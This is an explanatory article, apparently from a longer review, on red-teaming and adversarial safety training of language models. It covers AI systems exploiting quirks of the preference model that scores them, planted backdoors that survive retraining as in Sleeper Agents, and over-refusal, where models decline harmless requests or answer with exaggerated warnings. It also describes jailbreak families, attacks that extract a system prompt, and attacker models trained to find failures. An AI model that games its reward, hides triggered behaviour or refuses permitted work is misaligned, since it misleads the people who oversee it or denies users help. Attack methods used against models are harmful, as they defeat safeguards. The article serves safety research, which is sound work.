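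The preference model's scores are the less independent of the two measures, because RLHF trains a model to raise those scores. Bai and colleagues tested how far such scores can be trusted by splitting their comparison data in half and training a preference model on each half. They then trained a target model to score highly on the first preference model and used the second as a check. The two gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the first gave higher scores than the second. The target model had apparently begun to exploit quirks of the first preference model. This test wouldn't reveal any faults the two preference models shared.

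The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded, which could hide a modest improvement. So the 2022 data don't settle whether larger RLHF models were safer. If they were, the reason might be their larger preference models rather than their own size, because Ganguli and colleagues trained each RLHF model with a preference model of the same size. Bai and colleagues found that larger preference models were more robust, and that training with small ones eventually gave poor results.

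Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to attack at every size, judging by the workers' ratings. At 52 billion parameters, rejection sampling and RLHF did equally well by the preference model's scores. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that the models with rejection sampling tended to be harmless by being evasive. At least one of the sixteen sampled responses is likely to avoid the question, and the preference model often ranks it highest. Both methods still let through some very harmful responses.

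The simplest safety measure, showing a model fourteen sample conversations, hardly helped against the red team. In Anthropic's earlier paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), the same conversations had made large models noticeably less offensive on a fixed set of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that those prompts were less adversarial than their red team's attacks, which would explain the different results.

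### Harmlessness and helpfulness

A chatbot that declines every request is harmless but useless. Many of Bai and colleagues' early models had a milder form of this problem. They gave the same exaggerated responses to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy.

Bai and colleagues' models went too far in pursuing harmlessness while still having a lot to learn about helpfulness, partly because helpfulness data and red-team data reward opposite behaviour. When workers judge helpfulness, the better response usually does what the user asked, but when they judge red-team conversations, it often declines. A preference model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harm, and one trained only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance at predicting choices about helpfulness. Refusing is also easier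 to learn, because the model only has to recognise a risky request and decline, whereas a helpful response requires knowledge of the subject.

Anthropic's method of collecting red-team data made this worse. Each conversation continued from the response that the worker had picked as more harmful, so the data rarely contained a very good response to a harmful request. The researchers wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but after the first turn the data contained almost no examples of this.

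The researchers reduced the problem by using a larger share of ordinary requests in training. Larger preference models were also less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

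They recommended that other developers have workers choose the best response instead. But in early trials, having to provoke bad behaviour while selecting good behaviour confused some workers, who made mistakes.

### Llama 2's rounds of attack and retraining

Meta asked annotators to write prompts that they thought would make Llama 2-Chat behave badly, working from a list of risks and a list of attack styles that included role-play, misspelling and languages other than English. The annotators then compared the responses to each prompt and chose the safest. Meta used these comparisons to train a safety preference model and reused the prompts in RLHF.

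Meta also trained a separate preference model for helpfulness, so that neither model had to learn both goals. The reward was based on the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and on the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but 45% of unsafe responses scored above it. The model could therefore, in principle, earn a high reward for a helpful but harmful response to an attack that was not tagged because it was disguised as an innocent request.

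Meta trained five main versions of the model. Annotators supplied new comparisons every week, and before each new version Meta collected some using the latest model, because a preference model quickly becomes less accurate when the target model generates responses unlike those in the preference model's training data. For the first few versions, Meta trained with a form of rejection sampling. The largest model generated several responses to each prompt, the preference model selected the best, and Meta trained the model on those. Meta later added standard reinforcement learning.

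Retraining can also undo earlier progress. Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it was worse at writing rhyming poems than earlier versions. Meta corrected this by also training on the best responses from all earlier versions.

Alongside the annotators, more than 350 people took part in red-teaming exercises, including experts in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta analysed the results of each exercise, added them to the training data and attacked the next version. It tracked progress with two measures.

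The first measure was the number of prompts per person per hour that produced a response breaking Meta's rules. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time needed to find a working prompt rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. The second measure was the share of earlier successful attacks that a new version resisted, which averaged 90%.

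The 90% figure covers attacks that Meta already knew about and had used in training, so it is weak evidence about other attacks. The one in ten that still worked may be more informative, since these were the attacks Meta was best placed to stop. The hourly rate is a better test because red teamers could try something new. But it could also have fallen because they ran out of ideas, and it doesn't distinguish between types of attack. At 0.45 working prompts per person per hour, 350 people would still find about 157 every hour.

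Meta also checked whether safety training made the model refuse too much. It trained six versions with increasing amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, and kept the helpfulness data at about 900,000 examples. With more safety data, the model handled risky prompts much better and its average helpfulness score stayed the same, but it refused more legitimate requests. With all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but the rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous, such as one asking for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The average helpfulness score did not reflect these refusals because few ordinary requests contain words that look dangerous.

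Llama 2-Chat and Anthropic's 2022 models are long out of date. Developers still attack a model, retrain it and attack it again, but they have changed how they judge the responses.

### Safety training in 2025 and 2026

Language models now do much of the judging. An early example was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), which kept human feedback for helpfulness but used AI feedback for harmlessness. People write the principles, and a model compares responses according to them. This makes labels cheap and consistent, but a mistake in the principles, or in how the model applies them, affects every label.

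*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two related methods from OpenAI. Rule-based rewards divide a safety policy into clauses, so that training can reward a response for meeting each one. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o1 and o3 models, trains the target model to reason about the written policy before it responds.

These methods still mostly taught models when to refuse. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, o3 received two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. A change of wording can fool a model that judges requests by their apparent intent, and many attacks change little besides the wording.

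For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completions, a training method that rewards a response based on its content. One judge scores the response's safety, s, from 0 to 1, depending on how seriously it breaks the policy, and another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. Offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal well also counts as helpful.

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives low rewards to both dangerous answers and bare refusals. In an invented example, a complete answer with dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a general explanation without the dangerous details scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would earn 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely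 favor the refusal. Multiplication also addresses Bai and colleagues' problem, since a model can no longer get a top score just by declining.

OpenAI tested the method on two pairs of models. The controlled pair differed only in safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5's reasoning version, also differed in many other ways. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

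| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair: safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The method greatly improved helpfulness and slightly improved safety, at least in the controlled pair. The remaining failures also seem to have been less serious. On prompts related to biological weapons, an automated judge rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. However, in the controlled pair, automated judges found slightly more unsafe responses to openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though Yuan and colleagues think these additional failures were mostly minor.

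The prompts were a sample of what ChatGPT users had sent on sensitive subjects. They are a good guide to everyday use, but prompts from skilled attackers would probably be rarer in such a sample and harder to defend against.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. The paper itself aims to keep a model's refusals while making them more constructive.

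Judging the content of a response might also help with unfamiliar attacks. A judge that checks for dangerous instructions can detect them even if the request was disguised in a way it has never encountered, whereas a preference model trained on a crowd's choices may depend more on the kinds of conversation in its data. But judging content only makes the reward more accurate. The target model must still receive the disguised request during training for its response to be rewarded.

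People therefore do less labelling than in 2022, but developers still need them to write the policies, check the automated judges and, alongside attacker models, come up with attacks.

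## Whether the training protects against unseen attacks

Whether retraining protects a model against an unseen attack depends on what the model has learned from known attacks. A model trained on thousands of requests for insults might learn to recognise such a request in any form, or only in the kind of message that crowdworkers write. Its performance on the training data would be the same in both cases.

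### Why transfer might fail or succeed

A model can get a high score by relying on any feature that usually accompanies an attack. Casper and colleagues think this shortcut learning partly explains why adversarial training fails on new attacks. If nearly every role-play attack in the data begins by giving the model a character, the model can learn to refuse messages that begin that way. An attacker might then succeed by introducing the character later in the conversation.

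Another problem is mismatched generalisation, in which a model can handle kinds of input that its safety training didn't cover. A model learns to read many languages, styles and simple codes from its original training text, but safety training uses far less text and covers fewer of them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a complicated machine-written attack but answers the same request when it is written in the past tense or in a language with little training data. The problem can get worse as models improve, because a better model can answer harmful requests written in codes that a weaker model couldn't read.

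*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that safety training mostly suppresses abilities without removing them. If so, an unfamiliar prompt can still bring out a harmful ability.

The preference model can be at fault too, since it may reward the wrong replies to unfamiliar prompts.

Safety training may carry over to unseen attacks because, before red-teaming begins, the model has already been trained on text about poisons, fraud and abuse in many forms. It can often detect that a request is dangerous however someone phrases it, so safety training might only need to connect that ability to refusing. A modest number of examples could be enough.

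In a toy experiment, training first protected a model against an unseen attack, and further training then weakened that protection. In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), researchers trained a model never to write the word "purple", then asked it questions in French to see whether it would write "violet". It almost never did, though the untrained model did so readily. The researchers then trained it on a mix of ordinary questions and attacks that add a string of characters to the question, and it became worse at avoiding the French word. The first round of training had apparently taught the model something about the colour and not just the English word, and training against one type of attack partly undid this.

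### Holding out a family of attacks

Researchers can measure how well the training transfers to unseen attacks by sorting attacks into families, training the model on some families and holding out the rest. They then test it on new attacks from both groups. A model that has learned only surface features should resist the trained families but fail on the held-out ones, whereas one that has learned to recognise harm should resist both.

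The researchers also need each family's success rate from before training, since some families are weaker to begin with. Suppose attacks from two families each work on 60% of harmful goals. After training on the first family, its attacks work on 6% and the held-out family's on 45%. Training has stopped 90% of the successful attacks in the first family and 25% in the held-out one, so some of the protection transfers, but not much. The researchers must also test the model on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on every family.

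One held-out family of attacks may be unusually easy to detect, so a careful experiment holds out each family in turn. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) does this to test AdvGuard, a detector, on four families of attacks that try to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. When trained on three families, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the fourth and raised no false alarms.

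That is nearly perfect transfer, but all four families have the same goal, and a detector that has learned to recognise that goal can work with little information about the wording. A chatbot has to handle requests with many different goals, from insults to weapons. The result also depends on how researchers divide attacks into families. If two families are versions of one idea, holding one out is a weak test of transfer.

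### How long people need to find a failure

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the nonprofit Redwood Research had a language model continue short pieces of fan fiction. A classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can recognise them. They measured protection by how long people took to defeat the classifier.

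The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then added attacks in three stages. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss, though labellers judged that only 46% described an injury. A language model then paraphrased the handwritten attacks to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors wrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. The researchers trained a new classifier after each stage and kept the total number of examples the same, so any improvement came from the kind of data and not the amount.

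Contractors using the tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the first classifier and 26 minutes in the last. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. These figures measure protection against known families of attacks, because the last classifier had trained on both handwritten and tool-assisted attacks. Even that protection was limited, since one person could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day at 26 minutes each.

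The evidence on transfer comes from the two intermediate classifiers, which had never trained on tool-assisted attacks. Contractors with the tool still took longer to break each one than the one before, so training on handwritten and paraphrased attacks gave some protection against a later type. But the types were closely related, since the same sort of people were attacking the same classifier with the same goal.

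Most attacks that beat the last classifier also beat the earlier ones, which suggests that training left old weaknesses in place and created few new ones. The researchers also attacked the classifiers and found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they searched in different ways. So if one group takes longer on average to find a successful attack, that doesn't show that another group would find it equally hard.

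An ordinary test would not have shown any of this. On 100,033 new excerpts not written as attacks, each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries.

### Learning from one example of each attack

A developer who can't prevent every new attack might instead try to block new ones soon after someone uses them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a defence could learn from a single example. They used six types of attack, including encoded requests, conversations that gradually approach a forbidden subject, and very long prompts full of examples of bad behaviour. For each type, the researchers gave a language model one successful attack and asked it to write 1,000 similar ones about other harmful goals. They then trained a filter on the results. The filter checks each message before it reaches the target model, which stays unchanged.

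The researchers tested the filter on new attacks of the same six types and on altered versions of those types that it had not trained on. For example, they trained it on requests written in two codes and tested it on requests in Morse code. Averaged over three target models, the best filter reduced the success rate more than 240-fold for the original versions and more than 15-fold for the altered ones. If both had worked on 60 out of 100 goals without the filter, the original versions would work on fewer than one with it, and the altered ones on about four.

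Much of the filter's protection came from the generated attacks. When the researchers trained the filter only on repeated copies of the original examples, the average success rate over both sets of attacks was about 12%. Training with the generated attacks lowered it to 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also tried a filter that searched messages for patterns of characters. It did well on the known versions after seeing one example of each, but lost much more of its advantage on the altered ones than the best filter, a language model, did. This is what shortcut learning would look like, since a pattern of characters is purely a surface feature.

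All the altered attacks were variants of types the filter was trained on, so the experiment shows good transfer within attack types but doesn't test transfer between them. The result also depends on the developer noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly is not enough if a single harmful answer could do great damage.

### A trigger the red team doesn't know

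The hardest case for transfer is a backdoor, also called a trojan. Someone trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be any word or fact, so knowing about other attacks doesn't help a red team guess it.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, describes models with backdoors of this kind. One behaved harmfully when the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could strengthen it. The backdoor can survive because, if no training prompt contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves only when triggered gives the same responses as one that never misbehaves, and so receives the same reward.

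It is harder to explain why training would strengthen a backdoor. Training on inputs that nearly match the trigger might teach the model to distinguish the real trigger more sharply from everything else. But in some of their experiments, Casper and colleagues saw backdoors become more entrenched even when they trained on ordinary text with random disturbances, so this may happen without attacks.

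These results show that a model can pass every test a red team gives it, and keep passing after retraining, while still having a serious fault. Because researchers planted the backdoors, the results aren't evidence that ordinary models contain anything similar.

### Training without written attacks

Latent adversarial training is meant to remove the need to find a prompt that triggers a harmful response. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has computed so far. An attack succeeds by producing activations that lead to a harmful response. Casper and colleagues alter the activations directly, so nobody has to write a prompt that produces them.

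Let f stand for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the layers after it. For a prompt x and a desired response y, the training aims to find the parameters that minimise

the largest value of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y) over all δ no larger than ε

where δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. In each step, the computer first looks for the small change that makes the model do worst. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the desired response despite that change. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, but with δ added to the input x.

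Some of the altered activations could never result from a real prompt. Training against them might protect the model from attacks nobody has imagined, but it might also waste effort on attacks that can't happen.

The latent method's first results were mixed. Casper and colleagues tested an image classifier on 18 types of attack held out of training. On a combined measure of accuracy on ordinary and attacked images, the latent method improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the held-out attacks. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury-detection task, the latent method's advantage was only about 1%. When the researchers tried to remove backdoors from a language model, it did better with one set of training data and worse with another. They didn't test it on jailbreaks.

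Sheshadri and colleagues used a more directed form of adversarial training. It searches for a change inside the model that makes a particular harmful response likely, rather than any change that makes the model do badly, and trains the model to refuse anyway. They trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on plain harmful requests, none of them jailbreaks, and applied the changes to the numbers representing the words and to four deeper layers.

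Attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply succeeded 48.8% of the time before training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training, and 6.8% after the version with altered activations. Ordinary refusal training seems to have made the model more vulnerable to attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. Their success rate rose from 8.9% to 14.3%, whereas with altered activations it fell to 3.3% instead. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers read some of the responses and estimated that, in some cases, most of the ones the automatic grader had marked as harmful were not harmful.

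The method also worked on five models with planted backdoors. The researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like but not what triggered it. They scored the models' responses, with higher scores for safer ones. With the trigger present, one model scored −10.1 at first, −4.3 after direct preference optimisation and 2.5 when they combined this with altered activations. Direct preference optimisation alone left all five models below zero. Including approximate versions of the triggers, which another team had reconstructed, helped little, and four of the five models still scored below zero.

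By hand, however, Sheshadri and colleagues could still get past their jailbreak-resistant model with an ordinary-sounding question.

### Held-out tests in 2026

Hu and colleagues tested systematically for that kind of weakness. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in a gap anywhere in a text instead of only writing from left to right. Given a harmful response, the model can propose messages that might naturally have come before it. These prompts resemble ordinary language more than those from most automated attacks do.

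They tried this and four other attacks on differently trained versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows the share of 100 harmful goals for which each attack succeeded. "Altered word representations" means changing the numbers that represent the prompt's words before the model's deeper layers process them.

| Added training | Machine-optimised strings | Rewriting by another model | Random variations | Plain requests, repeated | Natural-sounding prompts | Any of the five |
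|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| Altered word representations | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Natural-sounding prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Natural-sounding prompts with altered word representations | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

Latent adversarial training protected the model well against three types of attack it had never trained on, but the model still failed on 94 of 100 goals when the prompts read like normal text. This suggests that it had not learned to recognise harm regardless of wording. The difference between the two results is probably due to mismatched generalisation, meaning that the training made the model resistant to disturbances around a fairly small set of requests, and most natural-language ways of asking for the same thing fell outside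 that range.

Training on natural-sounding prompts alone gave almost the reverse result. Machine-optimised strings succeeded about half as often as before, and rewritten requests less than half as often, so the protection did transfer to some unseen attacks. But random variations, such as scrambled spelling and capitals, still worked on 88% of goals. Only the combination did reasonably well against every attack, and its 32% on natural-sounding prompts doesn't measure protection against unseen attacks, because its training included prompts of that type. On Qwen2.5 14B, a somewhat larger model, at least one of the five attacks succeeded on 18% of goals with the combination, compared with at least 75% with the other methods tested.

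Hu and colleagues compare a model's average loss on its training prompts, which training lowers, with its average loss on all the prompts people might write, which is what matters. They prove that if a generator supplies the training prompts, the two averages differ by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε, between 0 and 1, is how far the generator's mix of prompts departs from the real one. With M at 1 and ε at 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. But nobody knows ε for real language. Attackers also look for the worst prompts, and a model with a low average loss can still fail on many of them.

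Their other results suggest that a red team should collect several effective prompts for each harmful goal. As they increased the number of different natural-sounding training prompts per goal from 1 to 16, the success rate of such prompts fell from 54% to 22%. When they trained on the 16 weakest prompts for each goal instead of the 16 strongest, 61% of attacks succeeded, which was worse than training on one strong prompt per goal.

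On a set of questions that test whether a model refuses harmless requests, Llama 3's helpfulness score fell from 66% to 46% with the combined method and to 44% with latent adversarial training. Some of the gains in the table may therefore come from the model refusing more requests in general, whether or not they are harmful.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a defence that adjusts the strength of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that control which words influence one another. The defence rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when the training also included handwritten jailbreaks and machine-optimised strings. It allowed 98.5% of harmless requests through in the first case and 97.7% in the second, so it wasn't simply refusing more. One would expect this if the model already had a general idea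 of harm and needed only a little training to act on it. But an average can hide a family of attacks that still gets through, and most of Hu and colleagues' defences also did well against machine-optimised strings but failed on natural-sounding prompts.

Results for separate filters vary just as much with the choice of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a filter that let through 3% of attempts from a program that repeatedly mutates and recombines prompts. When a language model wrote the attacks, 19% got through, even though the model tried a median of 24 prompts per goal and the program tried 720. A developer who had tested the filter only against the program would have underestimated the language model's success rate by a factor of about six.

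Together, the experiments suggest that protection transfers partially to unseen attacks. Transfer is strongest between similar attacks and can be almost absent elsewhere. Most of the experiments train models to refuse or train filters, without a preference model, so they provide little evidence on how often preference models misjudge unfamiliar responses. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are also small models from 2024. OpenAI has since tested GPT-5.6, a far more capable model, on held-out attacks as part of its work on training attackers and defenders together.

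Even a good score on held-out attack families covers only attacks that researchers chose in advance. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues as showing that attackers who know how a defence works can get past most existing defences.

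## Attack-writing models and the reward for novelty

A developer can have a language model write attacks instead of paying people to write them. This attacker model can generate hundreds of thousands of attacks for the price of the computing power, so wages and working hours no longer limit the search. But its attacks tend to resemble one another, and researchers have been trying to make them more varied.

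Perez and colleagues, at DeepMind, developed the basic procedure. An attacker model writes a question, the target model replies, and a classifier estimates the probability that the reply is offensive. The attacker was Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and the target was a chatbot made from the same model. The only human judgement came from the classifier, which the researchers trained on the dialogues that Xu and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers.

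Gopher dates from 2021, and the chatbot's only preparation for its role was a written prompt, so its failure rates are out of date. But the experiment also showed a trade-off between how often attacks succeed and how varied they are, which researchers were still reporting in 2026.

### Four ways to get attacks from a model

The simplest way to get test questions from a language model is to prompt it for them. The researchers gave Gopher the first line of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and had it continue the list, repeating this until they had 500,000 different questions. The prompt didn't mention offence, but the chatbot still replied offensively to 18,444 of the questions (3.7%).

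Next they put five of these questions into the list before Gopher continued it, so that it would imitate them. They picked the five at random but strongly favoured questions that had worked. The chance of picking a question was proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive, so a question with r = 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.1. This method, few-shot prompting, doubled the success rate.

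They also trained Gopher on the successful questions, which made it more likely to write similar ones. To keep the questions varied, they stopped after one pass through the data.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote a question and received a reward of −log(1 − r), which is 0.7 when r is 0.5, 2.3 when r is 0.9 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. The largest rewards therefore came from replies that the classifier was almost certain about. Training began from the model already trained on successful questions, and a KL penalty discouraged departures from that model. The penalty had weight α and the reward had weight 1 − α, and the researchers tried three values of α.

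To measure variety, they used Self-BLEU, a score for how much the wording of one question overlaps with that of others. They compared each question with its closest match among 1,000 others. Scores run from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more variety. They also divided the number of distinct three-word sequences in the questions by the total number of such sequences, so a higher result means more variety.

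| Source of the questions | Attack success rate (share of questions) | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
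| Few-shot prompting, small attacker | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% |
| Crowdworkers | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 tripled the success rate and removed most of the variety in the questions. At 0.3, 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had learned to ask what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which often drew a bad reply. Fixing the chatbot's replies on that one subject might stop most of these attacks.

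The small attacker had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of Gopher's size, and received no training, only a selection of examples that favoured successful questions even more strongly. It succeeded about as often as the most restrained version of reinforcement learning, with far more varied questions. Reinforcement learning was therefore worth the trouble only for higher success rates, which it reached by producing repetitive questions. But the small attacker's questions were cruder. The classifier rated 36% of them as offensive in themselves, about the same as for the crowdworkers, compared with at most 19.5% for reinforcement learning. Innocent-looking questions are probably more useful to find, since a chatbot can learn to react to insults fairly easily.

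Perez and colleagues also looked for failures that people had missed. They listed the 100 phrases in the attacker's questions that most often led to offensive replies, and 35 of those phrases never appeared in anything the crowdworkers had written. This is decent evidence that the model's attacks differed from the crowdworkers' attacks, although a new phrase can still belong to an old type of attack.

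Perez and colleagues could direct the same method at other harms by changing the line that Gopher continued. They generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number, and 3,206 of the chatbot's replies contained one. Some of the numbers belonged to hospitals or private people. Of the replies to the original 500,000 questions, 1,709 copied at least thirteen consecutive words from Gopher's training data. But in each case a person first had to think of the harm and then supply a way to detect it. Perez and colleagues point out that a hate speech classifier won't detect misinformation. An attacker model therefore searches widely only within the kinds of harm that somebody has chosen.

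They loosened this restriction in one experiment. They had Gopher generate 10,000 names of groups the chatbot might insult, instead of writing the list by hand, and then compared how the chatbot spoke about each. It was rudest about majority groups such as white men, perhaps because its prompt favoured minorities. A person still had to review the results, because the list also included groups such as gnomes and people who like brunch.

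### Why reinforcement learning narrows the search

An attacker model that keeps repeating a few attacks has undergone mode collapse. The cause lies in what the training maximises, which has the same form as in RLHF:

average harm score − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference model)

The classifier's harm score takes the place of the preference model's score, and the attacker takes the place of the target model.

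An attacker judged only by its average harm score does best by repeating its highest-scoring attack. For example, if it knows three attacks that score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, using them equally often gives an average of 0.89, while using only the first gives 0.90. The harm score alone is therefore the wrong objective for a red team that wants coverage.

The attacker can collapse even if all three attacks score 0.90. Every mixture of them then has the same average score, so the objective doesn't favor keeping all three. If the attacker happens to write one of them more often in the first few rounds, training reinforces that one more often, and it becomes more frequent in later rounds. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves a result of this kind for a simplified learner that chooses from a fixed set of options. With two common reinforcement-learning algorithms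 and no KL penalty, the learner ends up choosing one option every time, provided that each training step is small enough.

The KL penalty works against this collapse, since an attacker that writes only one thing has moved far from a reference model that writes many. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and leaves its source in place, so the outcome depends on the size of β. At the optimum, an attack's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(harm score / β) and then rescaled, as in RLHF. If two attacks are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.01 higher, that one becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the other when β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.001. No toxicity classifier is accurate to 0.01, so an attacker with a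 small β will discard good attacks because of score differences smaller than the classifier's error.

A large β also has a drawback, because it keeps the attacker close to a model that was never good at attacking. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes the same trade-off in an unrelated task, where the penalty preserved some variety if the starting model was already capable, but it lowered accuracy in training.

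### Paying the attacker for something new

Hong and colleagues, most of them at MIT, also objected that neither the harm score nor the KL penalty rewards the attacker for trying a new attack. Even an attacker that chooses at random will repeat itself if it chooses from the same twenty attacks. Their remedy, curiosity-driven exploration, comes from research on robots and video games, where programs often get stuck repeating the first thing that works. It gives a program extra reward for reaching situations it hasn't met before. They call the method curiosity-driven red teaming when it is applied to attacks.

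With the weights that Hong and colleagues chose, the attacker's total reward for one attack is

harm score − 0.001 × KL penalty + 0.01 × entropy bonus − word overlap − similarity of meaning

The entropy bonus is −log p, where p is the probability that the attacker would write a given attack. An attack it writes half the time gets a bonus of 0.7, and one it writes once in a million times gets 13.8. Multiplying by 0.01 reduces these to 0.007 and 0.14. The bonus makes the attacker more random, but at a given probability, an attack gets the same bonus whether or not the attacker has written it before.

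The word-overlap term is again Self-BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares each new attack with every earlier one since the start of training, and counts the short sequences of words in the new attack that have already occurred. The questions "What is the best way to cook rice" and "What is the best way to cook beans" each contain seven pairs of neighbouring words, six of which are the same. Of the four five-word sequences in each, three are the same. The measure correctly gives these questions a high overlap. But "How should I prepare a pot of basmati" shares no pair of words with either question, so the measure treats it as completely new, although it asks almost the same thing as the question about rice.

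The term for similarity of meaning is there to catch such paraphrases. A separate model, called a sentence-embedding model, converts each attack into a list of numbers, in such a way that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. If a and b are the lists for two sentences, their cosine similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and about 0 if the sentences are unrelated. The two questions about cooking rice should score high, even though they share no phrases.

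In a simplified case with a single similarity term of weight 1, where the other small terms cancel out, the attacker's reward is the harm score minus the attack's similarity to what it has written before. Repeating an old attack with a harm score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.9 − 0.95 = −0.05. A new attack with a harm score of only 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2 gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The similarity term therefore changes a 0.3 advantage for the old attack into a 0.45 advantage for the new one.

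In the same example, the old attack earns more reward at any weight below 0.4, so the attacker keeps repeating it. Suppose there is also a third, very unusual attack with a harm score of only 0.1 and a similarity of 0.05. At any weight above about 3.3, this attack earns the most, and the attacker generates odd, nearly harmless sentences. Only weights between these limits produce attacks that are both new and harmful, and the limits depend on how harmful the available attacks are.

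The memory makes the reward change during training. An attack that earned 0.4 the first time earns less when the attacker writes it again, so the attacker has to find new ones to keep its reward high. The attacks collected throughout training are therefore more useful than the final attacker, so Hong and colleagues scored all of them.

The method's comparison of meanings can miss paraphrases. The published formula adds up the similarities between the new attack and every earlier one, but Hong and colleagues also state that this term stays between 0 and 1, like the harm score, which is possible only if they average the similarities. An average over 10,000 earlier attacks hardly changes if the new attack paraphrases one of them. The term therefore rewards the attacker for differing from most of its earlier attacks, and it would still reward a paraphrase of a rare one. The word-overlap term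 does catch exact copies, so the two terms work better together than either does alone. *RedRFT* (2025), which re-implements five methods of this family in a common framework, includes a successor that instead compares an attack with its nearest neighbours in the memory.

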